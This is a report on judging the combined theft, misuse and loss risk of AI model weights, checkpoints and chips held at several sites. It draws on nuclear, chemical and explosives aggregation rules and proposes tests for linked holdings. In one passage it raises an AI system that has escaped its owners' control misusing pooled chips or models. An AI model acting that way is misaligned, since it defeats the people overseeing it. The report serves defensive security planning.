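# Assessing the combined risk of AI weights, checkpoints and compute held at several sites

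## What is held, where, and what can go wrong

Large AI developers, and states with their own AI programmes, may spread their weights, checkpoints and chips across several sites. For example, the working model might run in one data centre, with backups in another and more chips wherever power was available. Reviewers who assess the security of each site separately can pass all of them and still miss the combined risk. Assessing that risk means working out which holdings count as one, whether their dangers add up, and what someone who had more than one of them could do. No standard method for this seems to exist for AI, but regulators of nuclear material, chemicals and explosives have rules for when separate stores count as one, and those are the natural rules to borrow.

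### Weights, checkpoints and chips

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, treats them as the asset most worth guarding because they are the product of all the computing, data and technique that went into training. Press and academic estimates put the training cost of GPT-4 at $78 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. Anyone who wants to reproduce such weights has to assemble those inputs again, whereas a thief needs only enough chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure of the network before training, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. In 2024 RAND estimated the cost of running a frontier model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

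A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights from some point in training, often with optimizer data, the running averages that the training software keeps for each weight. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) reports that these data make up most of a checkpoint and that training cannot properly restart without them. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a model with 166.7 billion weights whose checkpoint takes up 1,863 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte), including 621 GiB for the weights, stored as 32-bit numbers. Stored as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each (*TierCheck*, 2026), the same weights would take up about 311 GiB, a sixth of the checkpoint. This smaller file can be made from the checkpoint, so an archive of checkpoints also contains the models themselves. The Olmo software can load a checkpoint onto a different arrangement of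 chips from the one it was saved on.

AI chips are processors specialised for doing huge amounts of arithmetic in parallel. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that the computing power behind modern models comes from thousands of these chips working together. A compute cluster is a set of chips linked to work on one task. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of the chips.

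Because chips differ, analysts often convert their speed into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would be as fast. Sources define this unit differently. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares peak 8-bit operations, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sets the unit at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that rate, 4,000 H100-equivalents running at peak speed would perform 10^24 FLOP, the largest training run the draft permits, in just under three days, and 2,000 would need just under six. Real runs would take longer because chips do not stay at their peak.

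Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy. Its *AI chips* records that in November 2026 it introduced an index for running models that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Two clusters with the same number of H100-equivalents may therefore perform quite differently on a given job.

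### A developer with three sites

Take a fictional developer with one valuable model, M, and three sites. All the figures for them are invented.

| | Site A | Site B | Site C | B and C together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of M | Yes, running | Yes, with its checkpoints | No | Yes, with its checkpoints |
| H100-equivalents | 4,000 | None | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Other holdings | None | None | Fine-tuning code, an open-weight model | Fine-tuning code, an open-weight model |

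Site A looks dangerous because it has M and the chips to run it. A reviewer at Site B finds an archive of files that nobody there can use. Site C has chips, an open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download) and fine-tuning code, which adapts a finished model by training it a little further. Many firms own chips. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model after its public release, so the open-weight model adds little risk. The fine-tuning code has nothing very sensitive to work on without M.

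If B's files were put on C's chips, however, the developer (or whoever had taken over both sites) would have a second Site A at half the size. Memory would not prevent this, since 2,000 H100s have 160 terabytes at the draft treaty's figure of 80 gigabytes each, and RAND puts the storage size of frontier models in the terabytes. Distance would not prevent it either, since a 25-gigabit-per-second link carries a terabyte in a little over five minutes. The barrier is whatever lock, network boundary or permission separates B from C, and someone reviewing either site alone would have no particular reason to examine it.

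Together, B and C could continue M's development as well as run it, because B's checkpoints include optimizer data and C has code for further training. In this respect, the pair goes beyond A as described. C may also hold the details of M's architecture. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), this kind of knowledge is spread across source code, documents and people's memories, and some of it can be shared in a short conversation. If C's engineers wrote their code with M in mind, the code reveals much of M's structure.

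I should not make B sound more innocent than it is.

A thief who owns or can rent chips does not need Site C. The pairing matters most for someone who already controls C but lacks a model worth running on it. This could be an insider, a government that has seized the building, or the developer's own management.

### Theft, misuse and loss

How the three sites combine depends on which outcome one fears, and there are at least three that behave differently.

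Theft or leak means that a copy of the weights reaches someone who should not have it. For M this concerns Sites A and B only, and one success at either is enough. RAND lists 38 methods of attack, including the use of additional, less secure copies, and warns that such a copy lets a thief succeed even where security is otherwise comprehensive. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, said that researchers' own laptops sometimes still hold copies. The size of the weights helps the defender somewhat. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that nobody can memorise terabytes or pass them on by word of mouth, and that moving them out unnoticed is hard.

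RAND grades protection against theft in five security levels, each named for the strongest attacker it should stop:

- SL1 should stop amateurs.
- SL2 should stop most professionals who make opportunistic attempts of moderate effort.
- SL3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, such as major intelligence agencies.
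- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, and the number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND interviewed 32 experts to help draw up the levels. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what developers would have to start building now to reach it by 2028 or 2029.

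The levels are ranks, so adding or averaging them gives no meaningful result. If an SL4 site and an SL2 site both hold M, a thief who can defeat SL2 security can get M, so the two sites together do not give M SL3 protection.

The people in charge of the sites, or an AI system that has escaped their control, could misuse pooled chips or models without stealing them. This risk depends on joint capability, meaning what an actor can do with several assets together. The draft treaty addresses one version of it, a forbidden training run split across several sets of chips that each stay below the monitoring limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The treaty treats chips as one cluster if they share a location, if the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on tasks together over a network. Under such a test, the chips at A and C might count as one holding or two, depending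 on the capacity of the link between them.

Loss or sabotage covers a fire that destroys the weights, an attack that stops the chips, and tampering that leaves a model in place but makes it unreliable. Thiergart and colleagues list confidentiality, integrity and availability as separate aims, and they expect hostile states to want to acquire advanced AI or deny it to a rival. The choice of building rules in their standard depends on whether the owner fears only the theft of weights and keys or sabotage as well. RAND's levels don't cover integrity or availability, so a high rating is no evidence that M would survive an attempt to destroy it.

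Site B shows why one score per site will not do. Its copy of M gives thieves a second target, but it also means that a fire at A does not destroy the model. The same archive raises one risk and lowers another. (It protects less well against tampering, if B automatically copies whatever A holds.)

### Four ways in which holdings combine

V(X) is the harm that somebody could do with a set of holdings X. For two holdings X and Y, we compare V(X and Y) with V(X) + V(Y). The numbers below are again invented.

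If two clusters run separate copies of an open-weight model to produce fraudulent messages, one making a million a day and the other two million, the total is three million a day. An additive rule, which sums over the separate holdings, gets this right because neither cluster needs anything from the other.

The harm from thefts at two sites can be less than the sum of the harms from each theft alone. Suppose a thief steals a copy of model M from Site A and could do 100 units of harm with it. Stealing an identical copy from Site B adds almost nothing, so the total stays near 100, whereas adding the two sites' figures gives 200. Holding a second copy does raise the chance that at least one theft succeeds, but an assessor has to keep that chance separate from the size of the harm.

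The combined risk can be greater than the sum of the risks at each site. Site C could cause 10 units of harm with its open-weight model. Site B has no chips, so it could cause none on its own premises. If M ran on Site C's chips, the total could reach 50 units, 40 of which appear in neither site's review. Thiergart and colleagues describe something similar inside a single machine, where an attacker gets data out by combining operations that are each authorised.

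Some holdings add nothing until their total reaches a threshold. The 166.7-billion-weight model mentioned earlier needs about 333 gigabytes of memory in 16-bit form. A machine with four H100s has 320 gigabytes, so the model does not fit. Two such machines linked together have 640, which is enough. A third only adds speed. Engineers can make this threshold less strict by compressing the weights or using slower memory, but doing so somewhat reduces quality or speed.

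A threshold is an extreme case of the combined risk being more than the sum of the risks at each site. It deserves separate treatment because the review of each site finds zero risk. An assessor who suspects that adding the risks understates the total can multiply the sum by a safety factor, but if the sum is zero, the result is still zero.

### Copies and kilograms

Rules for hazardous materials rely on the fact that a kilogram of uranium is in only one place at a time. Moving ten kilograms from one store to another leaves the first store with ten kilograms less and the total unchanged. A stocktaker who finds a shortfall therefore knows that material has left the store.

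None of this holds for weights, because they can be copied. When the developer sends M to Site B, Site A still has M. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, noted that a skilled intruder can likewise take weights without altering the original file, so perhaps nobody ever notices. Counting the files at A and B would not reveal the theft. This is one reason the stricter security schemes restrict outgoing data. RAND's SL4 calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave the weight store, and Thiergart and colleagues confine each protected store of weights to a single facility with a physical cap on its outgoing bandwidth. An owner who discovers a theft also can't usefully recover the weights, since the thief may have made more copies.

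Copying also reverses the usual advice about storage. Dividing a stock of uranium among several stores reduces how much one raid can yield, whereas each additional site with a full copy of M is another place where one raid can yield all of it.

Chips are much more like uranium than model weights are. Each chip is in one building, a stolen chip is visibly missing, and half as many chips provide roughly half the speed. A rule that counts quantities of uranium therefore has a fair chance of working for the 6,000 H100-equivalents at Sites A and C, but a much poorer chance of working for the two copies of M at Sites A and B.

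## How nuclear, chemical and explosives rules add up separate stores

A regulator of dangerous materials must first decide which stores to count together, and then how to combine the amounts in them. Combining amounts is easy for two drums of the same chemical and harder for uranium and plutonium. The rules below differ on both points, and two American agencies can reach different conclusions about the same stock.

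### The formula quantity

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civil nuclear facilities. According to its *Categories of special nuclear material*, the NRC groups materials into three categories by their potential for use in nuclear weapons, and Category I facilities face the strictest security requirements. The most important materials here are plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium-235.

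Category I begins at the "formula quantity". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.2 Definitions*, this is 5,000 grams or more, computed as follows:

formula grams = grams of U-235 + 2.5 × (grams of U-233 + grams of plutonium)

Suppose a facility has 3,000 g of U-235 and 900 g of plutonium. The uranium counts as 3,000 and the plutonium as 2.5 × 900 = 2,250, both below the Category I threshold of 5,000. Together they total 5,250, which puts the facility in Category I, although either material alone would have put it in Category II.

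This is an equivalent-quantity rule, which converts unlike items into one unit by fixed factors, adds them and compares the sum with a threshold. The US Code of Federal Regulations calls the unit a "formula kilogram" and defines it as 1,000 formula grams. The facility has 5.25 formula kilograms.

The calculation also works without a common unit. Plutonium alone reaches the formula quantity at 2,000 g, because 2.5 × 2,000 = 5,000. Dividing the amount of each material by its own threshold and adding the results gives a sum of fractions, here 3,000/5,000 + 900/2,000 = 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05. A total of 1 or more triggers the stricter regime. The two methods always agree because the factor of 2.5 is the ratio of the two thresholds, so setting the thresholds also sets how much a gram of one material counts relative to a gram of the other.

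That exchange rate differs at each threshold. The first three rows below come from the same set of definitions, and the fourth comes from the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 150.11 Critical mass*, which concerns the amount of material that could sustain a chain reaction.

| Threshold | U-235 alone | Plutonium alone | 1 g of plutonium counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category I | 5,000 g | 2,000 g | 2.5 g of U-235 |
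| Category II | 1,000 g | 500 g | 2 g |
| Category III | 15 g | 15 g | 1 g |
| Critical mass | 350 g | 200 g | 1.75 g |

A factor chosen to guard against bomb-making is therefore wrong for preventing an accidental chain reaction, even though the plutonium is the same. Anyone proposing a factor for converting between AI assets would have to state the harm and the threshold it applies to.

The regulator also sorts uranium by enrichment before adding it up. The formula counts U-235 only in uranium enriched to 20% or more, meaning that U-235 makes up at least a fifth of the uranium. A tonne of U-235 in uranium enriched to 19% adds nothing to the formula quantity and stays in Category II, however much more the facility acquires.

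The definitions include "contiguous sites", which are places under a licensee's control that the NRC deems close enough to each other for their material to be counted together. The definition gives no distance, so the NRC has to judge which sites qualify.

All these definitions were in force on 8 July 2026. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in June, would move physical security from prescriptive rules towards performance-based ones.

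### Radioactive sources behind one lock

Hospitals, laboratories and industrial firms use radioactive sources that would contribute little to a nuclear weapon but could injure people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) puts the number of larger sources under American regulation at about 80,000.

Regulators measure these sources in terabecquerels (TBq), where 1 TBq is a trillion radioactive decays per second. Each substance has its own threshold because some can do much more harm per decay than others. *Radionuclides of Concern*, the North Carolina health department's guidance on an earlier NRC security order, lists thresholds of 1 TBq for caesium-137, 0.8 TBq for iridium-192 and 400 TBq for promethium-147.

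A firm with 0.6 TBq of caesium-137 and 0.4 TBq of iridium-192 is below both thresholds. The sum of fractions is 0.6/1 + 0.4/0.8 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the firm has to apply increased controls to both sources. (The guidance is inconsistent about a total of exactly 1. Its formula requires more than 1, while its passage on small sources has "equals or exceeds".)

This holds only if the two sources are in the same place, which under the guidance means that breaching a single barrier, such as the locked door of a storeroom, would give access to both. If a locked safe is inside a locked room, the contents of the safe count separately from whatever is loose in the room. If the safe and the room are open at the same time, everything inside counts as one store.

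Suppose the firm keeps its caesium in the room and its iridium in the safe. Overnight, with both locked, it has two stores at 0.6 and 0.5, and neither needs increased controls. When both are opened for work in the morning, the firm has one store at 1.1. The guidance asks licensees to consider both the working state and the storage state, as far as practicable, and to use whichever gives the larger inventory. Here that is the working state, so the firm needs increased controls.

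The guidance gives the example of a room with two safes. Loose in the room are 0.12 TBq of californium-252, 0.18 TBq of cobalt-60 and 0.3 TBq of plutonium-238, whose thresholds are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 TBq. None reaches its threshold, but the fractions of the thresholds add up to 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.7, so the three together need increased controls. One safe contains two iridium-192 sources of 0.3 TBq each. Together they come to 0.75 of the threshold and need no increased controls while the safe is locked. The other safe contains a caesium source and an americium source that each exceed their thresholds, so they need increased controls wherever they are kept.

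Distance does not affect the result of the test. Two sources at opposite ends of a warehouse count together if the only barrier is one locked door, and two sources a metre apart count separately if they are in different safes. The quality of the locks doesn't affect the result either, nor does the chance that a thief will break two of them in one night. The guidance is about physical barriers, but on an AI developer's network a shared password could open several stores just as a shared door does.

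### Roll-up: how long would the thief need?

The US Department of Energy, whose sites include the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, has its own security rules, which consider whether a thief could collect a high-risk quantity by taking lower-risk quantities from more than one location. The department calls this "roll-up".

The Department of Energy's *Physical Protection of Special Nuclear Material and Vital Equipment* (1988) required an analysis of roll-up, the theft of Category II quantities from several places, wherever the total stock outside the best-protected areas and processes reached a Category I quantity. Analysts had to work out the number and type of actions a thief would have to perform, and how long they would take. The site's security plan then had to include suitable protection and state the risk that remained.

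The time a thief needs to empty both stores matters because guards take time to arrive. At Category I sites, the order required that enough guards respond to an alarm before intruders could finish what they were doing. Suppose, with invented figures, that two vaults each contain half of a Category I quantity. A thief needs 8 minutes to empty the first and another 9 to reach and empty the second, and the alarm sounds at the start. The thief gets half if guards arrive after 12 minutes, and everything if they arrive after 20. The stocks are identical in both cases, so the site could not tell from an inventory whether a thief could empty both vaults before guards arrived.

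Under the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Materials Control and Accountability* (2011), a technical standard that sites could adopt, sites by default protect material according to the total at a location. The exception is when a vulnerability assessment has shown that roll-up, the accumulation of smaller quantities into a larger one, is not credible. A location may be a single protected area, a building or a group of buildings.

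The standard gives an example of three storage areas inside one fence. It grades material by how readily someone could make a weapon from it. Grade B is pure material that needs no chemical processing, and grade C is material that needs a little.

| | Grade B plutonium | Grade C plutonium | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | 199 g | 1,800 g | III |
| Area 2 | 199 g | 1,800 g | III |
| Area 3 | 199 g | 660 g | III |
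| All three | 597 g | 4,260 g | I |

Grade C plutonium counts for a third of its mass, so the total is 597 + 4,260/3 = 2,017 g, just over the Category I threshold of 2,000 g. The three areas are each in the lowest of the categories shown, but together they are in the highest.

The figure of 199 g explains part of the jump. Category III begins at 200 g for grade B plutonium, and below that amount the standard compares each grade with its own thresholds and does not add the grades together. Area 1 is therefore in Category III because of its 1,800 g of grade C. If the grades were added, the total would be 199 + 600 = 799 g, which is in Category II. An inspector who correctly applied the rules to each area separately would never add the grades, but the three areas counted as one hold 597 g of grade B, which makes the addition compulsory.

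The Department of Energy adds together different grades of the same material, but it categorizes plutonium and uranium separately and uses the higher category. If the 3,000 g of U-235 and 900 g of plutonium in the earlier example are both pure metal, the Department of Energy would put each, and therefore the pair, in Category II. The NRC's formula puts the pair in Category I. Both agencies set the Category I threshold at 5 kg for U-235 alone and 2 kg for plutonium alone, so the results differ only because the NRC adds the two metals together.

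Later orders kept roll-up but changed who decides when it matters. Under the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Material Control and Accountability* (2023), a site that had ruled out roll-up to the full total had to apply the controls for the highest category that was still credible. Its accounts also had to be current enough to confirm that a planned movement would not breach the approved limits. This check catches a problem before the material arrives, whereas an annual inventory cannot. If several similar items, each below the one-gram accounting unit, could together become an accountable quantity, the site had to control and account for them too.

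In August 2026 the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026) replaced the 2023 order, although existing contracts keep the old requirements until somebody changes them. Sites must now consider roll-up when a "defined threat", the kind of attacker the site has to plan for, could collect enough material to reach a higher category, bring it to one place and complete the task. A designated federal official approves which arrangements of material need an analysis, which scenarios it covers and how rigorous it must be.

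The 2026 order relies on a judgement about attackers, whereas anyone could check the 1988 order's trigger against an inventory. Relying on judgement probably spares some sites a pointless analysis, since a large total poses little danger if nobody could plausibly collect it. But two sites with the same stock may be treated differently because officials made different assumptions about who might steal it.

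### Chemicals under Seveso III

The European Union regulates large stores of dangerous chemicals under its Seveso III Directive of 2012. The directive sets two thresholds, in tonnes, for each substance or class of substance. Sites above the lower threshold must notify the authorities and have a policy for preventing major accidents. Sites above the upper one must also produce a safety report and an emergency plan.

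The thresholds are 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, and 50 and 200 tonnes for anhydrous ammonia. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia is below all four. But its fractions of the lower thresholds add up to 6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1, so the directive covers the site. Its fractions of the upper thresholds add up to 6/25 + 25/200 = 0.365, so the heavier duties do not apply.

The operator has to do this sum three times: once for health hazards, once for physical hazards such as fire and explosion, and once for environmental hazards. A substance with more than one type of hazard counts in each relevant sum. If a site holds a purely toxic substance at 0.6 of its threshold and a purely flammable one at 0.6, neither sum reaches 1 and the directive does not apply. The reasoning is that a poisonous cloud and a fire are different accidents, so being close to the threshold for one does not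 bring a site closer to the threshold for the other. An AI assessor could likewise keep separate totals for theft, misuse and loss.

Operators count the largest amount of a substance likely to be present at any one time. They may ignore a substance at or below 2% of its threshold, but only if it is kept where it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site.

The summation covers only what one operator controls. Two neighbouring firms, each at 0.6, both fall outside the directive, although a single firm with the same tanks would be covered at 1.2. A separate provision on "domino effects" applies to neighbours that the directive already covers, but it does not add up their tonnages. Authorities must identify establishments whose closeness could make a major accident more likely or more serious. The operators must then exchange information and take the overall hazard into account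 in their safety plans.

This division makes some sense for chemicals, because a firm can hardly run a safety system for tanks it does not own. It would suit AI less well, because a developer often keeps its weights on chips that belong to a cloud company. If a rule assessed each company's property separately, each assessment would cover only part of the risk.

### Explosives that stand too close together

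In the United States, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) publishes a table of distances for magazines, the structures in which firms store explosives. The distances depend on the quantity of explosives inside and whether a barricade, such as an earth bank, stands in the way.

A barricaded magazine with 1,000 pounds of explosives must be at least 400 feet from any inhabited building and should be at least 36 feet from another magazine of the same kind. If a firm has two of these magazines 40 feet apart, each counts as 1,000 pounds and the 400-foot distance applies to each. If they are 30 feet apart, the ATF treats them as a single magazine with 2,000 pounds, and the required distance from inhabited buildings rises to 505 feet. The firm must measure that distance from whichever magazine is nearer to the building, as if it held all 2,000 pounds.

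A gap of ten feet therefore determines whether the quantities are added together, because within the shorter distance one explosion may set off the other. The danger grows more slowly than the quantity. Doubling the explosives increases the required distance by about 26%, since distance grows roughly with the cube root of the quantity, and increases the area that has to stay free of homes by about 59%. Adding the pounds is correct here, but doubling the estimated harm would overstate it.

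The ATF groups stores that a single blast could reach, while the guidance on radioactive sources groups those that someone could get into by breaking one lock. Ten feet of open ground may stop a detonation from spreading but would hardly slow a thief, so two buildings that far apart could reasonably count as two stores for accidents and one for theft.

### Harmless facts that become secret together

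Governments face a similar problem with information. Under Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order that governs American classification, officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts if together they reveal an additional association or relationship. That association or relationship must meet the ordinary standards for classification, and the separate facts must not already reveal it.

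A government laboratory might publish a staff directory, a list of equipment purchases and a calendar of road closures. Someone who combines them may be able to work out which team is moving a sensitive device, and on which morning. The laboratory could then classify a document that combines the three sources while leaving each source public.

No threshold or sum of fractions could produce this result, because each source contributes zero by itself. The official has to notice the connection and be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would cause. The method's great weakness is that two careful officials may disagree about what a set of documents reveals, or may both miss the connection, whereas one clerk can compute a sum of fractions from an inventory and another can check it.

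Restricting the compilation also does nothing to stop an outsider from collecting the same three public sources and making it again.

### What the rules take for granted

The nuclear, chemical and explosives rules depend on facts about their materials that regulators seldom need to state.

One assumption is that units are interchangeable. A formula gram counts the same whether it came from uranium or plutonium, and any gram of U-235 in suitable uranium is as useful as any other.

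Another assumption is that the quantity is conserved, so a theft leaves a gap. Licensees with mid-sized radioactive sources have had to check every week that the sources are still there. In April 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed dropping this duty, partly because staff who handle many of these sources every day would soon notice if one were missing. Both the weekly check and the argument against it rely on this assumption.

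The rules also assume that harm follows quantity, but nuclear agencies make exceptions. The Department of Energy's 2011 standard lets a site put intensely radioactive material in the lowest grade if the radiation would probably incapacitate a thief before the theft was complete. To check this, analysts list the thief's tasks, time each one and add up the dose. *Regulatory Considerations for Domestic Reprocessing Facility Physical Security*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories, goes further for plants that reprocess nuclear fuel, suggesting that for moderately dilute Category I material it could be enough to detect a theft in time for local police to recover the material promptly. That may be a sensible aim for a heavy load of diluted plutonium, but it would be nearly useless for weights, because a thief could copy them before the police recovered them.

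Finally, the assessor has to know the ways in. They need a list of entrances to apply the single-barrier test, and a route to estimate how long a thief would take. This is manageable for buildings because their layout usually stays the same.

The table sets these four assumptions against AI assets.

| Assumption | Model weights | Checkpoints | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units are interchangeable | No. There is no agreed exchange rate between models. | No. The value depends on the model and the stage of training. | Partly. H100-equivalents suit some jobs better than others. |
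| Quantity is conserved | No. Copying leaves the original in place. | No, for the same reason. | Yes. |
| Harm follows quantity | No for copies of one model. | Only weakly. Successive checkpoints come from the same model. | Roughly, if the chips can share the job. |
| Access paths are known | Doubtful. Networks, passwords and forgotten copies all add routes. | Doubtful. Backups add more. | Mostly for removal from a building, less so for remote use. |

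Weights fail the first three tests, so adding up the stores doesn't work even if the access paths are perfectly known. For example, the fictional developer holds copies of M at Sites A and B and 2,000 H100-equivalents at Site C. Suppose a regulator sets a threshold of 5,000 H100-equivalents and counts each copy of M as half a threshold (both numbers are invented).

The copies at A and B then add up to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and trigger the stricter regime, although a thief who already has one copy gains almost nothing from the other. B and C add up to 0.5 + 2,000/5,000 = 0.9 and do not trigger it, although running M takes both sites.

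The regulator might try to fix this by changing f, the fraction that each copy counts for. To catch B and C, f + 0.4 must be at least 1, so f must be at least 0.6. But two copies then count for at least 1.2, which makes the false alarm worse. With this threshold for chips, no value of f catches the dangerous pair without also flagging the redundant one. Counting M only once, however many copies there are, would remove the false alarm, but it would abandon the idea that each store contributes its own quantity.

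Even with M counted once, a high enough f would make the archive at B and the chips at C count as dangerous whether or not anyone could bring them together, because the sum has no term for the connection between them. The single-barrier test and the roll-up analysis were both designed to examine such connections, and they can do so without measuring the assets in a shared unit. An assessor can ask which lock or password separates B from C, and how many steps and how much time an intruder would need to get past it, without first deciding how many chips a model is worth.

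How much harm the connected assets could do is a separate question, and the reasoning behind classification by compilation suits it better than any of the sums. The assessor has to describe what M and C's chips can do together that neither can do alone, and the damage that would follow.

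## Listing the assets and deciding which count together

An assessor needs a list of the holdings and everything that connects them before asking which lock or password separates any two. There seems to be no published method for making such a list for AI. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that AI data centres still lack their own established security standards and guidelines. The procedure and tests below are therefore derived and have no track record yet. They apply the single-barrier test and the roll-up analysis to computer networks, with details from AI security documents where useful.

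### What goes on the list

The list starts with five kinds of entry: copies of model weights, checkpoints, compute clusters, cryptographic keys and privileged accounts. A cryptographic key is a secret number used to unlock encrypted files or prove that software is genuine. A privileged account is a login that can read weights, control machines or change other people's access. Keys and accounts do no harm by themselves, but they determine who can get access to the other assets, and one site may hold the keys to another site's assets.

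For each entry, the assessor records where it is, who owns it and who operates the machines. The assessor also notes whether each checkpoint includes optimizer data and records the size of each cluster in H100-equivalents. For each account, the assessor lists every system that accepts it and whether it can read, change, delete or run what is there. Backup programs, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) and other software can have accounts too. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous agents among a data centre's insiders.

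Finding every copy is the hard part of listing the assets. At a single data centre, weights may be in the chips' own memory, on local disks, in shared file systems and in bulk storage, and training software frequently saves new checkpoints. Guo and Tomlinson argue that conventional audits, which take a snapshot, are poorly suited to such places, and that operators need automatic logs of every point at which a person or system accesses the data. An assessor can compare the developer's own register with those logs and search for large files that the register omits. The search may still miss a copy that is compressed, encrypted or split into pieces.

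Chips are easier to list. The SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires the AI chips in its protected weight stores to be able to prove their identity and configuration to a remote party. A developer with such chips could automatically check part of its cluster list.

### Six links and a test for each

The next step is to draw the links between entries. Each link in the table has a test, and two holdings count as one if they meet any of these tests.

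| Link | Two holdings count as one if |
|---|---|
| Network | an intruder who controls one could reach the other and do the feared harm before anybody cut the connection |
| Administrators | the same person can open or command both (or the same two people, where two must agree) |
| Credentials | one password or key opens both, directly or by leading to others |
| Suppliers | one faulty or malicious product would defeat the protection of both |
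| Physical transport | drives travel between them, and one person could divert a drive together with its key |
| Ownership | one owner, manager or government could order staff to use both together |

The assessor applies the tests separately for theft, misuse and loss, because the same link can matter for one and not for another. If M were two terabytes, the 25-gigabit link mentioned earlier would carry it in minutes, while a link of 10 megabits per second would need about 18 and a half days. If staff would notice the transfer and cut the slow link within a day, the two sites remain separate for theft of the whole model. But they count together for misuse and loss, because a command to start a job on the other site's chips or delete its files is at most a few lines of text.

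The test for administrators has to account for rules that require two people to act together. The SL5 Standard requires this dual authorization for sensitive operations on the most valuable models, and at least one of the two people must come from the group with the highest clearance. This protects a site against one dishonest employee. But if the same two people approve operations at Sites A and B, anyone who corrupts both of them can compromise both sites.

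A developer following the SL5 Standard would already have much of the information about suppliers. It must keep a register of its direct suppliers, listing what each one supplies, which system uses it and how critical that system is. Sorting the register by supplier shows which sites depend on the same product. The register may not show a component shared by two different products, since it need only cover firms the developer buys from directly.

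For loss, the assessor should extend the supplier test to power, cooling and fire suppression. Thiergart and colleagues list isolating this shared infrastructure between distant secure areas as an open question. Guo and Tomlinson's draft covers the computing environment and leaves power, cooling, the site perimeter, the supply chain and personnel to a separate NIST project. An assessor who worked from that draft alone would have little help with several of the links in the table.

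A drive in transit is another copy of the model and stays on the list until somebody wipes it. If its decryption key travels by another route, the courier alone cannot read the drive.

Of the links between sites, shared ownership is the one on which theft and misuse differ most. A burglar gains nothing when one company owns two buildings, but a manager who can order the staff of both to cooperate doesn't need a stolen password. Neither does a government that can give orders to several developers. The list therefore has to name the owner of the weights, the owner of the chips and the operator of the building, which may be three different organisations. Guo and Tomlinson describe a related "trust dilemma" in shared data centres, where the users, the owner of the model and the operator each need protection from the others.

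### Following one password

An access list shows which accounts can enter a system. It does not show what an intruder would find inside, and that may be another password. The test for credentials therefore has to follow each failure to its end:

1. Choose one thing that could fail, such as an account, a key or an employee's honesty.
2. Write down every holding that this failure opens.
3. Search those holdings for further keys and passwords, and add whatever they open.
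4. Repeat until nothing new turns up.

The resulting set of holdings counts as a single asset in assessing the risk from anyone who could cause the first failure. Different starting points give different sets, which may overlap.

To try this on the fictional developer, we have to invent some accounts. A cluster administrator's account works at A and C. A backup program copies M from A to B every night, and its password is in a file at A. That password lets the program read the model files at A and read, write and delete files at B. C also has a local technician whose account works nowhere else.

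| First failure | Opens directly | Leads to | Full reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator's account | A and C | The backup password, stored at A | A, B and C |
| Backup password | B, and the model files at A | Nothing further | A (model files only) and B |
| Technician's account | C | Nothing further | C |

The cluster administrator could delete both copies of M in one evening. A reviewer at B would have no reason to think that this person could get in, because B's access list shows only the backup program and B's own staff. B therefore offers little protection against loss caused by the administrator. It also adds to the risk of misuse, because it holds the checkpoints needed to continue M's training.

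The developer could fairly easily keep the administrator's account from reaching B by having B fetch the files from A itself, using a password kept only at B. The account would then reach only A and C.

An encryption key can link assets held at different sites. Suppose the archive at B is encrypted, and the only copy of its key is at A, where the backup program reads it each night. A burglar who steals B's drives can't read them. But a fire at A that destroys both the running model and the key also makes the archive useless, so the two copies of M count as one for that fire, even if they are 500 miles apart.

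For each link between assets, the assessor should record what sort of attacker could use it, with RAND's security levels as a rough scale. Otherwise the tests could put everything a developer owns into a single, uninformative group, because the developer may have one chief executive, one login system and one chip maker. An ordinary criminal can use a password left in a file, whereas corrupting a chip maker's products probably takes the resources of a state. The same three sites may therefore count as three holdings against the criminal and one against the state, and the assessor has to report both results.

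When nobody knows whether holdings are linked, the sensible default is to count them together until somebody shows that they are separate, as the Department of Energy's 2011 standard did for stores of nuclear material.

### How the SL5 Standard keeps sites apart

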